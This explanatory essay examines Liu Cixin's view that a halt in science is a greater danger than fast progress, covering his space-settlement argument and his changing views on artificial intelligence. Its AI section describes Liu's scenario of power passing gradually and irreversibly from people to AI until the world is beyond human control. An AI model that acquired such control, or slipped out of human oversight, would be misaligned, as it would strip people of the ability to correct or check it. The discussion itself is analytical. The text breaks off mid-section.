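# Liu Cixin's technological optimism and his view that stagnation is the greater risk

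## Liu Cixin and the record of his views on technology

Liu Cixin (born 1963) is a Chinese science fiction writer, best known for *The Three-Body Problem* and its two sequels. He also writes essays and speaks often about humanity's long-run future. He is optimistic about technology, and he thinks the gravest danger is that science slows or stops and people stay on Earth. He considers this a greater risk than any particular technology advancing too fast.

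Liu came to writing from engineering. *Sci-fi author finds productive forces a 'shocking leap'* (Yang and Zhu, 2024) reports that he was born in Beijing, moved to Yangquan in Shanxi province as a child, and started work at the Niangziguan Power Plant at 22. The magazine *Science Fiction World* published his first stories in June 1999 and serialised *The Three-Body Problem* in 2006. Ken Liu's English translation won the Hugo Award for best novel in 2015, making Liu Cixin the first Asian writer to receive it. By 2024 the Three-Body trilogy had sold more than four million copies outside China.

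Liu stated his thesis most plainly in a public dialogue with the visiting arts professor Sheldon Brown at New York University's Shanghai campus on 12 September 2018. *Sci-fi author speaks of our shared destiny*, a local news report from SHINE, quotes him as saying that the "biggest risk is hindering the development of science", which he contrasted with "the drastic development of a certain technology". According to the report, he also opposed "forbidden zones" in science, meaning fields of research closed off because their results seem too dangerous. He added that humanity "will have a bright future, but the key lies in choosing wisely."

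Two sources besides the reporter's notes record Liu expressing this view or one close to it. NYU Shanghai's own account of the evening, *Liu Cixin Demystifies Sci-Fi Writing*, prints only five questions and answers and does not include the sentence about the biggest risk, but one answer is similar. Asked whether there were parts of the universe that humans should not explore, Liu said that people should go wherever they can and minimise any harm. Compared with the risks of exploring, he said, "the danger of not exploring is much greater for humanity." A month later he toured Germany with Wang Jing, who interpreted for him. Her account of the trip, *Sci-Fi Phenom Liu Cixin on Fame, Morality and the Future*, quotes him telling audiences that "the greatest danger of science and technology is to stop its development." He added that Chinese intellectuals disagree with him and attributed his own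 view to his engineering background.

SHINE called Liu "a rational optimist", but that is the reporter's description, and nothing suggests that Liu used it. "Firm optimist" is closer to his own voice, although it appears in reported speech. *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity's future with AI* (2024) says he described himself that way to Global Times in April 2024. He claimed to be optimistic about the future of humanity, with technology as a condition. Heiewed that future as bright if scientific development continues and people don't settle for the comforts of life on Earth.

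### Optimism, stagnation and existential risk

Technological optimism is the view that continued scientific and technical progress will on balance solve humanity's problems, including those that technology causes. An optimist in this sense can still expect a good deal of harm along the way, and Liu does. In Germany he said that science and technology bring disasters as well as benefits, and gave the example of last century's nuclear confrontation, which he thought had almost destroyed humanity.

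Critics often define techno-optimism less kindly. *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (Current Affairs, 2023), written against a manifesto by the technology investor Marc Andreessen, defines it as "blind faith that market capitalism and technology will solve the world's problems." That definition fits Liu badly, because his case in these interviews doesn't rest on markets and he repeatedly says that the outcome depends on human choices. It is fairer to ask whether his faith in science is blind in some other way.

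Stagnation is a lasting slowdown or halt in science and technology. Liu often links it to humanity's failure to settle space, though one can happen without the other. In a 2019 conversation at Brandeis University with the literary scholars John Plotz and Pu Wang, which they published as *To Reach the Pure Realm of the Imaginary*, Liu imagined a future Earth with its forests restored and nobody in sight, because ten billion people live happily inside one supercomputer. He called this happiness horrible. Computing has not stagnated in that world, but people have stopped moving outward into space, and Liu said that even a very prosperous future without interstellar travel would not be a good one. When he warns about a "halt", then, he could mean a halt in technology or in space settlement.

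An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Liu uses only the words "risk" and "danger", at least in English translation. A fifty-year pause in physics would be stagnation but not an existential catastrophe. Stagnation would become one only if it never ended, or if it left people exposed to something that then killed them. Liu's claim that a halt is the greatest danger of all therefore needs a link between stagnation and catastrophe, and his link is the idea that everything on Earth eventually comes to an end.

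### The catastrophes in the fiction

Readers who know Liu only from his novels may find his optimism about technology surprising. His trilogy is about an alien civilisation, the Trisolarans, that sends an invasion fleet to Earth. The second volume proposes the "dark forest" theory, a bleak explanation of why the universe seems silent. In this theory, every civilisation needs above all to survive, and civilisations keep expanding while the matter in the universe stays finite. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, or rule out that a weaker neighbour will make a sudden technological leap and become a threat. So even civilisations that mean each other no harm have reason to hide or to strike first.

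The first volume comes closer to Liu's thesis, because in it imposing stagnation on another civilization is an act of war. The Trisolarans worry that human science will have overtaken them by the time their fleet arrives, so they build a device called a sophon to stop it. A column on Liu and AI by the investment firm Jiyuan Capital, *刘慈欣谈AI* (2026), describes how the device works. The aliens unfold a proton into two dimensions, etch circuits on it and fold it up again, which gives them a computer the size of a particle. On Earth, it interferes with particle physics experiments so that scientists can no longer get stable, credible results, and the Trisolarans don't need to kill them.

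Liu's fiction can illustrate what he says elsewhere about technology, but it is poor evidence that he believes it. Some scholars would encourage reading the sophon as the thesis in fictional form. *China Turns Outward* (2019), an article in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, argues that Liu's fiction and essays make sense only when taken together. Liu, however, told Plotz and Wang that ninety percent of his effort goes into telling a compelling story, and that any message is something he notices afterwards or that critics supply. The plot also supports more than one reading. It makes blocked physics a disaster, but a technologically superior civilisation causes that disaster, so a reader who fears powerful technology could claim the novel just as easily.

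Liu can write such stories and still be an optimist partly because he doesn't think science fiction predicts anything. At NYU Shanghai he said that it lays out possibilities, and that authors often pick the least likely ones because they make the best stories. He compared the ones that come true to a broken watch being right twice a day. In Germany he called the trilogy one of the darkest possibilities among many. When a bookshop owner asked whether it was a game of the mind and not his worldview, Liu replied that "game" was "very accurate".

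He has not been wholly consistent about this. On the same tour he called it responsible to show readers the worst possibilities so that they can prepare, and such a warning is only worth giving if the danger is at least somewhat real. China Daily (2017) quoted him complaining that readers wrongly apply the dark forest to relations between human societies. He said that humans belong to one species and can talk to each other, while civilisations around different stars don't have that opportunity. This sounds like a defence of the idea as it applies to those civilisations.

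By October 2026 he was keeping more distance from the darker themes of his fiction. In People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), an interview for the twentieth anniversary of the serialisation, he said these themes were originally "narrative devices meant to engage readers" and that, if he could go back, he might hesitate to include them. With so many readers, he felt he had lit a fire that he could no longer control. The Chinese original, Chen Yuanyuan's *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* (2026), shows more clearly that he is bothered by people now taking a device for attracting readers as a real law about civilisations in the universe. Although he seems to have given up this law himself, in the same conversation he treated caution towards aliens as common sense, like teaching children not to open the door to strangers.

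Liu's work is rarely only about disaster. When Global Times asked about the theme of saving the world, which runs through many of his novels, he called himself an optimist and described the rescues as a collective effort by all of humanity. In Germany he said that he differs from most Western science fiction writers in trying "to describe the light". Liu appears to believe both that terrible things are possible and that people with enough science will get through them.

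### How far the sources can be trusted

Liu has never set out his view of technology in a systematic treatise, so readers have to piece it together from occasional essays, award speeches, forum discussions and many short interviews, often in Chinese state media and often in translation. These sources vary widely in quality. *现实的引力与想象的边界* (Mi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is among the better ones. It is a transcript of a March 2026 forum that Liu attended as head of a Beijing institute for science fiction and future technology. *科幻创作如何讲好中国故事* (2026) is among the weaker ones, because the newspaper condensed a discussion among four novelists to what its editors considered the highlights.

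Even reports of the same event differ slightly in wording. SHINE wrote that for Liu "it is important" not to set up forbidden zones in science. The version from the state news agency Xinhua, reproduced in Dongbei Net's *Chinese sci-fi writer provokes concerns about future of humanity in lecture* (2018), has "more important", and it follows a sentence about fears of robots taking over jobs and the planet. The added "more" means that Liu puts open research ahead of those fears, rather than only supporting it. Neither report quotes the remark directly, so the difference in wording is weak evidence of his view.

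The English version of Liu's October 2026 interview in People's Daily makes him sound more optimistic than he did in Chinese. In the Chinese text, he makes a typical complaint about stagnation, saying that the distance people travel into space has shrunk a great deal since the Apollo moon landings. The English version instead has him say cheerfully that since Apollo 11 "space has felt increasingly within our reach." It also omits a passage in which he says that an AI far beyond human intelligence would be like an alien and would confront humanity with a question of survival. That passage may have been cut for length, since *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (Chen Xi, 2026), an English report from another state outlet, keeps the point. Where a Chinese original exists, it should take precedence over the translation.

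A deeper doubt is that Liu's setting may have shaped the views he professes. Enthusiasm for science suits Chinese state media, and Chinese science fiction writers have had their own reasons to profess it. Zhang (2022), in *The Politics of Truth in China*, describes how officials and critics long expected the genre to teach scientific truth to the public. During the Anti-Spiritual Pollution Campaign of 1983, a political drive against supposedly harmful cultural influences, People's Daily printed a demand that science fiction serve communism and modernisation. The writer Ye Yonglie gave up the genre, and Tong Enzheng went into exile in the United States. Zhang thinks this history helps explain why Liu embraces scientific truth, while a writer like the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem could mock it.

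This is probably partly true, but it doesn't fully explain Liu's thesis. He told his NYU Shanghai audience that he rejects the traditional Chinese idea of science fiction as a way to spread knowledge, and that he treats science as raw material for stories. He has also made the case for science and space to German audiences and American academics, who had no such expectations of him. The setting more likely affects which of his views are recorded, since an editor at a state newspaper has good reason to print Liu's hopes for the future and less reason to ask him hard questions about them.

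Liu's own prose is a useful check because it doesn't pass through an interviewer or interpreter. In November 2026 he published an essay in People's Daily on his fellow novelist Wang Jinkang, *刘慈欣人民日报撰文谈王晋康* (2026). Liu admires the way science always wins in Wang's books, at whatever cost. He also notes Wang's fear that technology, like fire, may burn everything if people don't control it carefully. He attributes that fear to a deep understanding of history and culture, which he says he himself lacks. This is a surprising admission from a confident optimist, and it shows at least that he does not regard people who worry about technology as merely ignorant of it.

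It is fairly clear that Liu considers a halt in science and exploration more dangerous than going on. He said so to different audiences in 2018, and his remarks in 2019 and 2024 point the same way. In 2026 he said that his outlook on the world had not changed in twenty years. The record shows much less about how he would apply this view. In these interviews he gives no probabilities and no timescale more exact than "the long run". It is also unclear from them whether he opposes every limit on research when he opposes forbidden zones, or only permanent bans on whole fields. He seldom has to answer such questions in short interviews, which is one reason his 2007 dialogue with the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan, who argued back, is more valuable than its length suggests.

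## Why Liu thinks a halt in science is the greater danger

Together, Liu's essays and talks from 2001 to 2026 contain an argument with five premises. The numbering and most of the wording here are not his.

1. Conflicts and crises come from limits on the environment and on resources, and only advancing science relieves them. Liu said this in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV in early 2023.
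2. Earth cannot supply a fully modernised humanity, but the solar system could support the population of 100,000 Earths. Liu told an audience at the United Nations this on 20 April 2023, in a speech that appeared as UN News' *Humanity must get out of the cradle*.
3. Over the long run, humanity either spreads through the universe or dies out. Liu takes this choice from the English novelist H. G. Wells, and he repeated it at the forum of 28 March 2026.
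4. Progress is already slow outside information technology, whose success hides this. The claim comes from the same UN speech.
5. Digital comfort draws people away from space. Liu said so in Washington on 8 November 2018, when he accepted the Clarke Award for Imagination in Service to Society.

These premises support two conclusions that Liu tends not to distinguish, that science must not stop and that people must leave Earth. The premise about conflict supports only the first. The 100,000 Earths and the choice from Wells are reasons for leaving Earth, and they support continued science mainly because spaceflight depends on it. Progress may also be slowing, and digital comfort may be drawing people's interest away from space. These last two points prove neither conclusion, but they are meant to show that the danger is already present.

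At the UN, Liu came close to separating his case for science from his case for space settlement. He said that sustainable development needs uninterrupted scientific progress "whether we hold on to Earth or dive into the universe". Somebody who thinks space settlement is a fantasy can still agree with him about science, but it is harder to support settlement without also supporting science. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, made this point at the March 2026 forum when he said that people would struggle even to leave the solar system with chemical energy alone and called for breakthroughs in nuclear fusion.

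### Limits on Earth

The premise about conflict is the broadest of the five, and Liu defends it least. It rests on the idea that if every society wants to live as the richest ones do and the supply of resources is fixed, one society's gain is another's loss. Liu said at the UN that modernising all societies would need far more than the planet can provide, "and this makes development a threat." Science can ease the conflict by increasing the supply or by reducing how much each person needs.

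People can also settle conflicts over resources by sharing them differently, so science is not the only remedy. Liu accepts this in another context. At the March 2026 forum he raised a political remedy, saying that if machines take over most work, society may have to change its most basic rules of distribution, including the principle that those who do not work do not eat. Science may still be necessary in the long run, because sharing a fixed supply differently does not make it larger, but this is a weaker claim than the one he made to CCTV.

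In his fiction, Liu shows less patience with political remedies. In *The Sun of China*, China builds an enormous solar panel in low orbit and uses it to relieve drought in the country's northwest. Imbach (2021) observes in *Chinese Science Fiction in the Anthropocene* that the story detaches the environmental crisis from human behaviour and makes it a technical and economic challenge. Liu also often portrays environmentalists unfavourably. In the Three-Body trilogy, the Trisolarans spread environmentalist ideas among China's urban elite to weaken its interest in technological progress.

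In a 2018 interview quoted in Kaminski's *Leaving Gaia behind* (2021), Liu came close to dismissing environmental protection. He said it was probably too late to save Earth, but that "if we hold back research, our fate will be sealed." At the UN, however, he said that environmental protection, the fight against climate change and green lifestyles were undoubtedly important, and that humanity would need them to thrive for the foreseeable future. The occasion may have encouraged him to say so, but the concession fits his argument, because settling the solar system would take centuries and people would need a habitable Earth in the meantime.

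### From smaller humans to 100,000 Earths

In *Review of A View from the Stars*, which covers a collection of Liu's translated stories and essays, Gan finds that Liu changed his mind about whether the solar system has enough resources between two pieces written ten years apart. In the earlier piece, "Civilization's Expansion in Reverse" (2001), Liu argued that the solar system could not sustain a civilisation that kept expanding outward. He suggested that people might intervene in their own evolution to make themselves smaller. According to SFcrowsnest's *A View From The Stars*, a 2024 review of the same collection, he imagined people as small as bacteria. He did not think they would necessarily lose their intelligence, given how much data already fits on a small silicon chip.

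By 2011 Liu had reversed his view of the supply. According to SFcrowsnest's summary, "One and One Hundred Thousand Earths" presents two futures in which humanity spends either huge sums on protecting the environment or smaller sums on exploring the solar system, using its resources and perhaps colonising it. Liu favoured space, partly because something other than human activity, such as an ice age, could cause environmental collapse however much people spent on preventing it.

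In the UN speech, Liu repeated the figure from 2011 but left out the choice between the two budgets. He listed what the planets and the asteroid belt contain, including water, metals, organic matter and fuel for nuclear fusion. He also said that Earth might feed 100 billion people. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives a population of ten quadrillion. The number is less helpful than it looks because it is based on how many people Earth could feed. Liu's case for leaving Earth is that the planet cannot give everyone a modern life, which is much harder than feeding them.

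Gan warns that the ideas in both essays work "more as thought experiments than as serious judgments", which is a good reason not to treat the shrinking of humanity as a policy Liu once supported. The figure of 100,000 Earths deserves to be taken more seriously, because Liu repeated it twelve years later when he appealed to an international audience for investment in research.

### How long 100,000 Earths would last

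Liu gives no date at which the solar system's resources would run out. The following calculation is not his, but it uses his figure. Suppose that humanity now uses everything one Earth can supply in a year, and that its use grows at a steady yearly rate *g*. After *t* years it uses (1 + *g*)^*t* times as much. It reaches the solar system's limit when

(1 + *g*)^*t* = 100,000, so that *t* = ln 100,000 / ln(1 + *g*).

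At 1% yearly growth, *t* is about 1,160 years, and at 2% it is about 580. The time is so short because steady growth keeps doubling the total. At 1%, the total doubles about every 70 years, and going from one Earth to 100,000 takes fewer than seventeen doublings.

Settling the solar system would therefore only postpone a limit on growth. A hundred billion more solar systems, each as rich as this one, would last about another 2,550 years at 1% annual growth. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so people could not reach most of those systems in time.

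Liu was closer to the truth on this point in 2001 than in 2011, but his 2001 remedy has the same weakness. People a tenth as tall would have about a thousandth of the body mass, and if their needs fell in the same proportion, that would allow about 690 years of 1% annual growth.

Liu could reply that growth need not go on forever. A population that levelled off at a very high standard of living might stay within the solar system's limits for as long as the Sun shines, provided it recycled its materials. He would have to give up some of his rhetoric, since he told the UN that "to continue to grow, one must get out of the cradle". He could also reply that a thousand years is a long time for research, and that scientists might use it to find ways of living well on less. Under this second reply, continued science matters more than settlement, which only gives scientists more time.

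Liu could also make his case without relying on growth. Even a small population with modest needs could die out if it all lived in one place, and that danger hardly depends on how many Earths' worth of resources the solar system holds.

### Spreading out or dying out

At the March 2026 forum, the astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan asked Liu whether he still thought humanity's future had to lie among the stars. Liu said yes, arguing that in the long run, staying on Earth for ever can only end in extinction. He quoted H. G. Wells as saying that humanity will either spread throughout the universe or perish completely, with no point in between. Liu was probably paraphrasing the end of *Things to Come*, the 1936 film Wells wrote, where a character says the choice is between all the universe and nothingness.

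He gave no further argument, but one is easy to supply. If a planet faces a small yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone on it, and the risk never falls, the chance of escaping for ever is zero. At a yearly risk of one in a million, a civilisation on one planet has about a 37% chance of lasting a million years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting ten million. A civilisation spread across many planets could survive the loss of one. The ice age in Liu's 2011 essay is a poor example of such a catastrophe, since humans with stone tools survived the last ice age.

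The claim that there is "no point in between" is harder to defend. A civilisation might settle a few planets and moons and go no further. Liu described a similar future in his Clarke Award speech, where he looked forward to a time when Mars and the asteroid belt are boring places where people earn a living, and Jupiter's moons are expensive tourist attractions. Even then, he said, the nearest star would remain out of reach. Such a civilisation would be protected against most disasters that could strike Earth, but not against the death of the Sun. Perhaps Liu sees it as a stage on the way to the stars.

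In the same answer in March 2026, Liu said that such travel is not necessary in the short term, and that Elon Musk's case for migrating to Mars in particular does not hold up logically. The reviewer at SFcrowsnest, by contrast, took the 2011 essay as a reason to cheer Musk on. Liu did not explain what was wrong with Musk's logic. He probably objects to the idea that people need to move to Mars soon, rather than to Mars as a destination, since he told People's Daily in October 2026 that he hoped humanity would travel there.

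In the Chinese text of the October interview, Liu also considered whether robots and AI could do the exploring. He said that people arriving in person has a meaning of its own, and that he hoped for voyages with humans aboard. The resource premise doesn't justify sending humans, because machines could mine asteroids and send the metal home. Liu also hoped for more than he expected, since he said in the same interview that humans could never spread through the universe with their present abilities, though AI might help them past those limits.

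Of the five premises, only the choice from Wells lets Liu rank the dangers. If staying on Earth means certain eventual extinction, then a technology that people need in order to leave is the smaller risk, as long as it probably won't kill everyone. This reasoning works best against a permanent halt. If travel to the stars can wait for centuries, research in one dangerous field can presumably pause for a few decades. To warn about the present, Liu therefore needs some reason to think that a slowdown has begun and might last.

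### Slow progress and digital comfort

At the UN, Liu said science fiction writers had expected cities in orbit, millions of people living on Mars, and mining operations beyond Neptune by 2023. Only information technology had advanced as far as they imagined, he said. Computing had advanced so fast over thirty years, and had entered so many parts of life, that it created an illusion of rapid progress everywhere. He compared technological progress to a tree whose lowest fruit people have already picked.

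It is odd that Liu measures scientific progress against old science fiction, since he denies that the genre predicts anything. The cities on Mars may never have been a realistic expectation, and if so, their absence is weak evidence about the speed of science. The comparison with fruit is more useful because it offers a cause. If the remaining discoveries are harder to make, progress will slow even when nobody tries to stop it, and keeping up the old pace will take more effort each year. Lifting bans on research would therefore not be enough, which explains why Liu asked his UN audience for a longer-term plan, more investment in basic research and large-scale international cooperation.

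Liu also worries that people prefer comfort to exploration. In the Clarke Award speech, he said the world had moved in the opposite direction from Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which ships sail to Saturn. By 2018 the Moon landings were a distant memory, and crewed flights went no further from Earth than the distance the high-speed train through his city covers in two hours. He quoted the complaint "You promised me an ocean of stars, but you actually gave me Facebook." People had grown comfortable in the space information technology created for them, he said, and preferred virtual reality to the hardships of real exploration.

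This is doubtful as history, because the last crewed Moon landing was in 1972, long before anybody could retreat into the internet. Liu's own 2011 essay contains a better explanation. He named the economic pressures and political tensions of the 1960s as the main motives for the landings, according to Finch's *A View from the Stars*, another review of the collection. Kaminski similarly dates the end of American techno-optimism to the *Challenger* disaster of 1986 and the end of the Cold War, when the story of a space race no longer seemed relevant. If rivalry sent people to the Moon, its decline is enough to explain why they stopped going, and digital comfort could at most help explain why the public didn't mind.

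Liu thinks science fiction itself also shows this loss of interest, having given up Clarke's vastness for the narrow, inward world of cyberpunk. He still held this view in a discussion published in January 2026, saying that American science fiction had turned from the stars to humanity itself and had lost much of its vitality as it matured. This may be a fair judgement of the genre, but it is weak evidence about everyone else, since engineers can keep building rockets even if novelists lose interest in space.

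Liu's claim about comfort is more convincing as a warning about the future than as an account of the past. The magazine Xinmin Weekly quoted him in December 2021 describing people who could easily spend their whole lives in one room and still experience every landscape in the world. At the March 2026 forum, he said humanity could fall into a trap if machines do most of the work and most people sink into the comfort that technology provides. He found it hard to imagine what would become of their minds and culture.

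Even so, virtual life need not lead to extinction. At the same forum, Liu talked about *The Wandering Earth*, his story in which people move the whole planet to escape a threat to the solar system. He said that if he rewrote it today, a more obvious option would be to upload everyone to a server. All of humanity would then fit into one very small machine and be much better able to survive. This is close to his idea from 2001, with software in place of bacteria-sized bodies, but it also resembles the supercomputer full of happy people that he had called horrible in 2019.

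His objection to such a life must therefore rest on a judgement about what makes a future worth having, as well as on survival. He made that judgement in the Clarke Award speech, in a line that exists in two versions. In the text that China Daily published, Liu calls any future without space travel gloomy, "no matter how prosperous our own planet becomes." Liu (2018), in *Cixin Liu's Acceptance Speech at the Clark Awards ceremony in 2018*, a blogger's transcript of the recording, speaks instead of a future "without the interest in the sea of the stars". The Chinese text refers to space travel, and he used nearly the same words in March 2026, so he probably means the travel itself. In either version, somebody who would be content with a long and peaceful life on Earth need not share his judgement.

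## How Liu weighs the risks of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is the hardest case for Liu's view that a halt in science is the greatest danger. It is advancing fast, and Liu accepts that it may surpass people, but he hopes it will carry civilisation to the stars. Since 2017 he has come to expect more from it, and sooner.

### From 2017 to 2025

On 17 November 2017, Liu discussed AI in a live broadcast with Hao Jingfang, a fellow novelist and Hugo winner. Li Sikun's report on the event, *听刘慈欣郝景芳畅想AI时代* (2017), points out that Liu had expected little of AI in the Three-Body trilogy. Two centuries into the future, the characters have perpetual motion machines and synthetic food, but no AI that can manage a person's finances. Liu told Hao that the media had greatly exaggerated AI's near-term effects and that human-level AI was still very far away. He thought people might be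 underestimating the long-term effects, since an AI as intelligent as humans could overturn every part of society.

Hao raised the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that more than 90% of people would become a "useless class". Liu replied that this fear rests on the assumption that people must work to earn a living and a place in society. He said that no scientific law requires this and that a future society could let people live without working. He partly agreed that AI would increase inequality, because not everyone has the education or talent for the jobs that remain, but he thought the poorest people in that future might live as only the rich do now. His answer addresses living standards but not power, since someone with a comfortable income may have no say over the machines that provide it.

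Liu also argued that AI could eventually copy almost everything unique to humans. He reasoned that creativity and emotional intelligence are activities of the brain, which obeys the same natural laws as everything else, so a machine could do what the brain does. At most, this shows that such a machine is physically possible, and it leaves open whether or when anyone will build one.

By May 2023 Liu had used ChatGPT to help write a speech. Tracy Qu of the South China Morning Post quotes his prediction that the chatbot's influence "won't result in AI-ruled humans like what happens in science fiction". In April 2024 he no longer played down the near-term effects, telling Global Times that AI would soon replace human work in many fields and that in the long term it might surpass human intelligence and change how people understand the world.

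That October, Liu told Yang and Zhu that scientists might once have needed years to work out the structure of one protein, while AI could do nine in a second. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper had just shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI model that predicts these structures. Liu thought this "shocking leap" mattered most because it changed how people do science. At the same event he compared taxi drivers' worries about driverless cars in Wuhan with the Luddite movement, in which British workers destroyed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. He expected a new era if people made "the right choices", but the report doesn't record what they were.

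Liu also revised his opinion of AI as a writer. China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025) reports that in December 2024 he did not intend to use AI in his own work but thought it might soon write well. According to Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025), he had once agreed with the common view that AI only recombines data and so lacks emotion and life experience. By March 2025 he thought the gap between human and machine cognition was smaller than people assume, and told fellow writers that "we should stop comforting ourselves".

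### A road with no return

At the forum of 28 March 2026, the investor Mi Lei asked Liu whether people who outsource their thinking to AI are evolving or degenerating. In Mi, Liu and colleagues' transcript, Liu describes a gradual transfer of power in reply. People first give AI repetitive and fairly unimportant work and the authority to do it. AI then takes on more important decisions, and may eventually handle most of the work and decisions that keep society running.

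Liu called this a road with no return. If people asked for their power back, AI might well give it to them, but by then they might not want it and would no longer be able to use it. He thought Mi's question would hardly matter then, because the world would be out of human control.

In this account, people could end up with as little control as if AI ruled them, without any machine being hostile or seizing power. The account is therefore compatible with Liu's 2023 prediction that AI would not rule people as it does in science fiction.

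Two other speakers gave reasons to think people would lose the ability to take back control. Zhou Hongyi had been learning to program with AI and found that it wrote more code than he could read. He expected people to hand reviewing and maintenance over to AI too, until they could no longer write code themselves. Zhang Shuangnan asked where future experts would come from if AI did the basic work that beginners now train on.

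Losing skills would not in itself be permanent, because people can retrain or keep a skill alive on purpose, as airlines do when they have pilots practise flying by hand. The loss becomes permanent only if people also stop wanting to decide things for themselves. Liu offered no evidence that they would. Zhang was more hopeful and said that people would solve such problems once they recognised them, but recognising a problem does little to help people who prefer to leave it to a machine.

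Liu said that people seem to have no good choice about AI taking most jobs and can only adapt. He saw two possible outcomes. Either people fail to manage their relationship with AI and something like the Luddite unrest follows, or they reform the distribution of income and adapt successfully. He said it was hard to tell which outcome was the good one and which the dangerous one.

In 2017, Liu suggested a life without work as an answer to people who feared AI. By 2026 he also saw it as a possible trap, because people living in such comfort have little reason to want their old responsibilities back.

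An irreversible loss of control might count as an existential risk even if nobody died, and it would result from scientific progress rather than a halt in science. Liu did not draw this conclusion, but it counts against his claim that a halt is the greatest danger.

### Affection for AI

Liu sounded much less uneasy in his October 2026 interview with People's Daily. He said that most people worry about whether AI will replace or conquer humanity, but that he has "a strong affection for AI" because it could break through human limits in intelligence and strength, which he attributed to humans having evolved to survive in the wilderness.

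The English version again softens Liu's view a little by describing AI as "a catalyst" for humanity's ultimate goals. In Chen Yuanyuan's Chinese text, humanity may in the end have to rely on AI to achieve them. Both versions include a claim that reads in English, "That future may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful."

Liu seems to have gone further here than he did a year earlier. HKUST (2025), the Hong Kong university that gave him an honorary doctorate, quotes him as saying that AI might overcome human limits by "disseminating human civilization across the cosmos". In 2026 he spoke instead of the future of Earth's civilisation, which might not include humans.

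The interviewer also asked about the singularity, the point at which AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence and changes society beyond prediction. Liu thought this picture might be too simple. Even if AI did advance that fast, he said, humanity would have "many cards to play". He thought human-machine integration, the joining of human minds or bodies with computers, would more likely advance alongside AI, so people could join AI if they couldn't beat it.

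Liu warns in the Chinese text that AI could become like an alien and put human survival in question, but only if it passes the singularity while people stay at their present level. This is compatible with his more cheerful answer, because integration is meant to move people beyond that level. His reassurance therefore depends heavily on whether integration would work.

### Whether merging would help

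In March Liu had doubted that it would. When Mi said that humans and AI would evolve together into a new kind of intelligent being, Liu replied that this idea might be a way for humans to console themselves. He compared AI to an express train that doesn't stop at stations. It would pass people in an instant and keep pulling away, leaving them no time to catch up. Adding a small human part to something so far ahead would make little difference.

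A simple calculation, which is not Liu's, supports him. Suppose that a human mind contributes ability *h* to a merged mind, that the AI contributes *A*, and that the two simply add up. The human share is then

*h* / (*h* + *A*).

If AI starts out as capable as humans and doubles in ability every year, the human share of their combined ability falls from half to less than 0.1% within ten years.

However, a person and an AI might divide the work rather than simply add their abilities together, with the person supplying the aims and the AI the means. Liu came close to this idea in October, when he said that only the humanities can answer what makes human life valuable, and that they may matter more as AI takes over technical work. This arrangement depends on getting AI to pursue the aims that people give it, which is known as the alignment problem. Liu did not explain how to solve it.

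In March, Liu also doubted the technology, saying that brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, still belonged largely to science fiction. Scientists know very little about how the brain produces consciousness or forms memories. Mi objected that the newest devices can already control movement and speech, and can let blind people "see" some things. Liu answered that these devices read patterns in brain waves and translate them into commands, which is far from passing memories or thoughts between brains. He accepted that this might become possible.

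By October he was saying that brain-computer interfaces were also advancing rapidly, and that people and AI might increasingly merge. The two positions can be reconciled if in March he had in mind a sudden leap in AI and in October a slower advance, but he gave no reason for his new confidence in the interfaces. The occasion may partly explain the change. At the March forum he was resisting another speaker's optimism, while in October a newspaper had asked him how people should cope. His March argument deserves more weight because it was more detailed.

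### Whose survival counts

Much of the remaining tension comes from the difference between two things Liu might want to survive: humanity, and a civilisation that began on Earth, whoever or whatever continues it. If AI spread through the galaxy after the last human had died, humanity would be extinct but this civilisation would not. Wells's choice between spreading through the universe and dying out does not allow for this outcome, because he treats humanity and its civilisation as one thing.

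The difference affects how people should rank the risks. The following example compares the chances of different long-run futures if people develop AI quickly or cautiously. The numbers are illustrative, and Liu gives none.

| | Humans survive and civilisation spreads | AI spreads without humans | Neither survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick development | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Cautious development | 80% | 5% | 15% |

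In this example, caution is more likely to lose everything, because a delay might become the permanent halt that Liu fears. Someone who cares only about civilisation should choose quick development, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 85% for caution. Caution is the better choice for someone who cares only about humans, because it saves them 80% of the time, compared with 60% for quick development. Both people could agree with Liu that a permanent halt would be a long-term disaster and still disagree about how fast to develop artificial intelligence.

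Liu seems to care about both, since he also wants people to travel into deep space themselves. Perhaps he thinks it best if people go, second best if AI goes without them, and worst if nobody goes. This ranking would explain how he can love AI and still fear that comfort will keep people at home, but not how much danger to humans he would accept to ensure that something from Earth reaches the stars.

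Liu also did not explain why a future without humans would be meaningful. He compared AI to an alien, and few people would be consoled to learn that aliens had filled the galaxy after humans died out. He might reply that AI would be humanity's heir and would achieve what humanity had hoped to. AI would differ from those aliens in having been made on Earth, but that matters little unless it also keeps something that people value.

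Jiyuan Capital reports in its column on Liu and AI that he compared people faced with a vastly superior intelligence to an ant on a table, which cannot judge how intelligent humans are. If people could not understand an intelligence that succeeded them, they could not easily check what it valued.

### Faster science and more passive people

AI could weaken one of Liu's reasons for worrying about stagnation, his claim that rapid progress in information technology hides slow progress elsewhere. The protein model is information technology, but it speeds up work in biology. If AI could do the same across the sciences, progress in computing would help end the slowdown Liu describes in other fields.

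The same machines could make the comfort trap worse. Virtual entertainment gives people a reason to stay at home, and AI could also take away their reasons to learn difficult skills or make decisions. Science might then advance faster than ever, but people would no longer take part in it. Liu would probably find this troubling, even though it would not be stagnation.

Liu's argument for continued science only partly answers AI's critics, because they can agree that science should go on and still ask who will do it. In 2024 Liu praised AI for changing how people study nature, but in March 2026 he said that people may later be unable to take such work back from AI.

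### The cards Liu does not name

Liu did not say in October which "cards" humanity could play. Jiyuan Capital's column contains one possible answer. The column summarises an interview Liu gave in late 2026 to Shipindao, a Chinese video channel, but mixes his remarks with the firm's own commentary, so it is weaker evidence than the forum transcript.

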